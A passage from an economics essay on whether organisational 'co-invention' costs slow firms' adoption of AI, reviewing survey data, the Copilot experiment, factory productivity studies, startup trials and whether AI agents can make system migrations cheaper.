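| 99% | Catheterisation | Catheterisation |

At 50 per cent, the doctor values the stress test at $125,450 and immediate catheterisation at $122,000. The administrators value them at about $8,560 and $9,250, so they prefer immediate catheterisation. They could withdraw the stress test, but the doctors might resist and a regulator might get involved. The hospital might then have to change its billing or its doctors' protection from liability. To avoid the conflict, it might decide not to adopt an algorithm that would help its patients.

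The amounts are invented, so the example shows only that such a conflict is possible. It also complicates the third premise, because the two sides agree again once predictions are almost perfect. A better algorithm can therefore make co-invention harder at one stage and easier at a later one. Agrawal and colleagues add that a hospital that rejects the early version may never collect the data it needs to reach the later version.

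Greenstein's example in the podcast interview, automated reading of dental X-rays, involves less conflict but still a lot of co-invention. He said a student whose parents were dentists could collect 10,000 X-rays from their files and train an algorithm to find 90 per cent of cavities. The algorithm would be worth nothing by itself. It would have to work with the equipment dentists use across the country and with insurers' fraud checks, handle the dozens of other things dentists look for in an X-ray, and be updated regularly. But most dentists would not resist it, because they dislike reading X-rays and don't charge for it, and the software would leave them more time for the treatments that earn them money.

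## Is co-invention slowing AI in firms, and can AI make it cheaper?

American firms are adopting AI quickly, but most use it for a few tasks that fit into existing jobs. Co-invention costs would produce this pattern, because drafting an email with AI requires far less change than letting it settle insurance claims. But the same pattern would appear if AI were good at drafting emails and unreliable at settling claims. Experiments and studies that follow firms over time help separate the two explanations.

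### Many users, few uses

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, which raised the share to about 18 per cent. It stayed between 17 and 20 per cent until May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October it was 24.6 per cent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

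That is slightly faster than firms expected. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to extra questions in the survey and reported that firms expected the share to reach about 22 per cent by autumn. Only around one in ten businesses responded, so the figures could be inaccurate if firms interested in AI were more likely to answer.

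Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the Census figure with those from a survey of workers and an Atlanta Fed survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the purchase records of customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company.

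| Measure | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counting once (Census Bureau) | Autumn 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms, weighted by employees (Bonney and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI in their jobs (Federal Reserve) | End of 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp customers that pay for AI (St. Louis Fed) | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | Winter 2025–26 | 69% |
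| US firms, weighted by employees (Atlanta Fed) | End of 2025 | 78% |

Brown (2026) explains in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that the Census survey gives a ten-person landscaping company the same weight as a bank with 40,000 employees. The Atlanta Fed weights by headcount, so when one executive answers yes, the firm's whole workforce counts toward the adoption rate. Comparisons by firm size are also hard to interpret. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six Census surveys to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21 to 24 per cent in each size group below 50 employees. This gap may not mean that large firms find AI easier to use, because they have more departments and a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses AI.

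Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Two thirds of users used AI only to assist with existing tasks, and just 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, measured how much text organisations generated with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, the amount roughly quadrupled by March 2026. Growth sped up in early 2026 in every group of adopters at once, however long they had had the product. If slow learning within firms had mainly been holding them back, earlier adopters should have sped up first. Better models or new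 features are a likelier cause. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of reorganisation, and the study has no data on productivity or changes in firms' routines.

The same study gives some support to the co-invention explanation. Firms that had spent more on sales and administration before 2022, a rough proxy for organisational complements, were more likely to adopt AI. But the link was half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, in a sample without technology and research-heavy sectors.

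### Less email, as many meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. Access reduced the time they spent on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent of the average worker's previous email time. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings.

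Dillon and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft, think coordination explains the difference. A worker can reorganise an inbox alone but needs everyone's agreement to shorten the weekly team meeting. They also considered whether Copilot made meetings more productive, leading people to hold more of them. That should have changed the kinds of meeting people held, and they found little sign of it. The document results fit the coordination explanation less well, because the clearest time savings were on documents with several authors, which workers finished about 25 per cent sooner.

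In the experiment, each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the median participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. Teams had little reason to redesign their meetings around a tool that most of their members lacked. The result on meetings may therefore reflect too few users and too little time as much as any high cost of co-invention.

Workers with access to Copilot used it in 6 per cent of weeks on average at one firm and in 75 per cent at another. A worker's firm explained about a quarter of the variation in use, more than five times as much as their industry did. Everyone had the same product, so weak models cannot explain the gap between firms. Training and management are plausible causes, but the experiment did not measure them.

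Some gains require little coordination. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in Alibaba's customer service, in which an AI assistant helped the weaker agents most, especially with speed. Even so, the paper recommends treating deployment as a problem of process design and leaving the best agents more discretion.

### Factories that adopted before ChatGPT

The fullest evidence of costly adjustment comes from older kinds of AI, such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers, with AI use measured in 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread in late 2022.

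They estimated in three ways how productivity differs when AI use is one standard deviation higher:

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Otherwise similar plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise | About −44% |

The last estimate applies only to the roughly 3 per cent of plants that adopted AI only because their managers saw no shortage of expertise. These plants were much less digitised than average and probably had poor data for AI to learn from. The estimate also assumes that a manager's view of the plant's AI expertise affects productivity only by influencing whether the plant adopts AI. McElheran and colleagues called the results "causal evidence" in a version from April 2025, but by December they said they were not aiming for definitive causal estimates.

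Firms that were using AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 then grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. Together, the two periods look like the productivity J-curve, though the recovery may be overstated because it leaves out firms that failed.

McElheran and colleagues argue that the early losses reflected real disruption, not just uncounted investment. Plants that used more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, which also dropped useful management practices. Fewer of their shop-floor employees reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. Using earlier estimates of what such practices are worth, McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' losses to dropping them.

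Co-invention explains this better than the alternatives. Low benefits would not lead to faster growth later, and weak technology should have hurt young plants as well. But we can infer little about chatbots from the size of the losses, because a plant that installs machine vision may have to rebuild a production line, while an office can cancel an AI subscription the following month.

The managers' own explanations are more ambiguous. When asked what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43 per cent named cost, 28 per cent named the difficulty of finding a business use, and only 12 per cent named a lack of expertise. Managers who can't find a use may not have worked out how to apply AI in their firm yet, or it may have no worthwhile use there.

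### Showing firms where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested whether firms are overlooking existing uses of AI. They gave 515 fast-growing startups technical training and access to leading AI models. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI. The rest attended general entrepreneurship workshops, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

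The startups that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the other startups, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They didn't want more staff than the others, and they wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment. The largest revenue gains went to the top tenth of firms, so the typical startup gained much less than the average.

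This is the best evidence that not knowing how to reorganise limits what firms get from AI. Both groups had the same models, the same technical help and the same ten weeks, so none of these can explain the result. But the result also weakens the argument for a long delay, which depends on good ways of using a technology being hard to copy. Here, a few case studies were enough to produce large gains within weeks. One startup in the programme built a system that classified contracts, checked compliance and priced bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 without hiring technical staff.

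Startups, however, are unusually easy to teach because they have few employees to retrain and no old system to keep running in the meantime. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with insurers or hospitals, where the argument implies that co-invention costs would be highest.

### Productivity so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives reported that AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and the Americans expected 2.25 per cent. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so low use explains the lack of change at least as well as an expensive reorganisation that has not yet produced gains.

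In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found that firms investing more in AI staff have had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the decade before. They trace the gains to jobs that build organisation capital, the durable knowledge of how a particular firm can produce more efficiently. This fits the co-invention argument well. But AI also improved greatly over the same years, and an association cannot show how much of the gain came from better models.

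Better models can matter suddenly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps and show that gains can rise unevenly with AI quality, because AI that can handle several neighbouring steps lets a firm automate them as a chain. A simpler calculation gives the intuition. Suppose a claim passes through ten steps, and AI gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It completes the whole claim correctly with probability *p*¹⁰:

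0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A firm has little reason to reorganise around a model that is 90 per cent accurate, because someone has to check nearly all of its output, but it has a strong reason at 99 per cent. An observer could therefore think that high co-invention costs are holding firms back when the firms are waiting for better models.

### Can AI do the co-invention?

Unlike client/server computing, AI can help with its own adoption. An employer with an old payroll program could have AI agents read the code, write down the rules it follows, produce a new version and compare the two systems' cheques until they matched. The same agents could connect the payroll to other old programs. Working out how to rewrite in-house programs seems to have delayed the start of many moves to client/server, and AI would help most with this work.

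There is still little evidence that AI lowers co-invention costs, but Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes one closely related case. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG connected its records of past system migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation, to an AI assistant sold by the software company SAP. Consultants could then use the assistant to find out which conversions were safe and which custom features tended to break. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. These results were not compared with a control group.

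The KPMG case is also relevant to the claim that knowledge of how to adapt a technology accumulates slowly. Consultants work on many clients' migrations, and an AI system can make what they learn available on the next job. Customers can then buy some of their co-invention as a service. But KPMG had to do some co-invention itself, choosing the useful documents from about three million.

Spending on AI suggests that customers are finding uses for it. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. This is strong evidence against slow adoption but weaker evidence of deep use, because revenue measures what customers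 pay rather than what they gain, and a few heavy uses could account for much of it.

Perhaps AI should be compared with the personal computer instead of client/server. In *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, Bresnahan treats the personal computer as a technology that spread without large co-invention costs. An office worker could start using a spreadsheet without asking anyone else to change. Chatbots are even easier to adopt because they need no new hardware, and Dillon and colleagues note that people often bring them to work before their employer has a plan. The Copilot results look similar, since people quickly changed how they did their own work but made few changes to how the group worked.

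Office workers had personal computers for years while the payroll stayed on the mainframe. If chatbots follow the same course, nearly everyone will use them soon, but firms' core operations will change later. The comparison does not hold if AI agents can convert core systems, which no spreadsheet could do.

### When the code is cheap

Rewriting the payroll program does not settle who may approve a raise or who is responsible for a wrong cheque. It also does not end a conflict like the one between doctors and administrators in the emergency-department example. Customers can object too. McElheran and colleagues cite Klarna, a Swedish firm that replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor.

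Bresnahan's estimates from 2002 give a sense of how much would remain. For each dollar that sellers spend on invention, buyers spend 3 to 10 on technical work and 12 to 110 on business change. If AI made the buyers' technical work free, their co-invention costs would fall by

3 / (3 + 12) = 20 per cent at the low end, and 10 / (10 + 110) ≈ 8 per cent at the high end.

Bresnahan and Greenstein's more modest 1994 estimates imply a saving of roughly two fifths. All these figures are rough and describe older technology. Treating the two kinds of work as separate also probably understates what AI could save. A firm that can build a trial system in a day can test several ways of organising a department and abandon the bad ones cheaply. Kim, Kim and Koning interpret the growth of the startups they studied as partly a result of cheaper experiments.

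No study directly measures the technical or organisational costs of co-invention. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that no data source now in use can identify co-invention. There is little evidence on the technical costs beyond cases such as KPMG's. The factories and the Copilot experiment provide better evidence that the organisational costs exist, but the only good evidence that anyone can lower them comes from startups.

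New firms may avoid much of the organisational work. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-based startups were 25 per cent smaller, with flatter hierarchies and a lower share of managers, yet investors valued them about as highly. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that startups whose work was more exposed to generative AI became more productive and grew faster after the release of ChatGPT.

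Such firms will be able to take customers from established ones faster in some industries than in others. A new software company can sell to anyone with a credit card, but a new hospital still needs a licence, doctors, contracts with insurers and patients who trust it.
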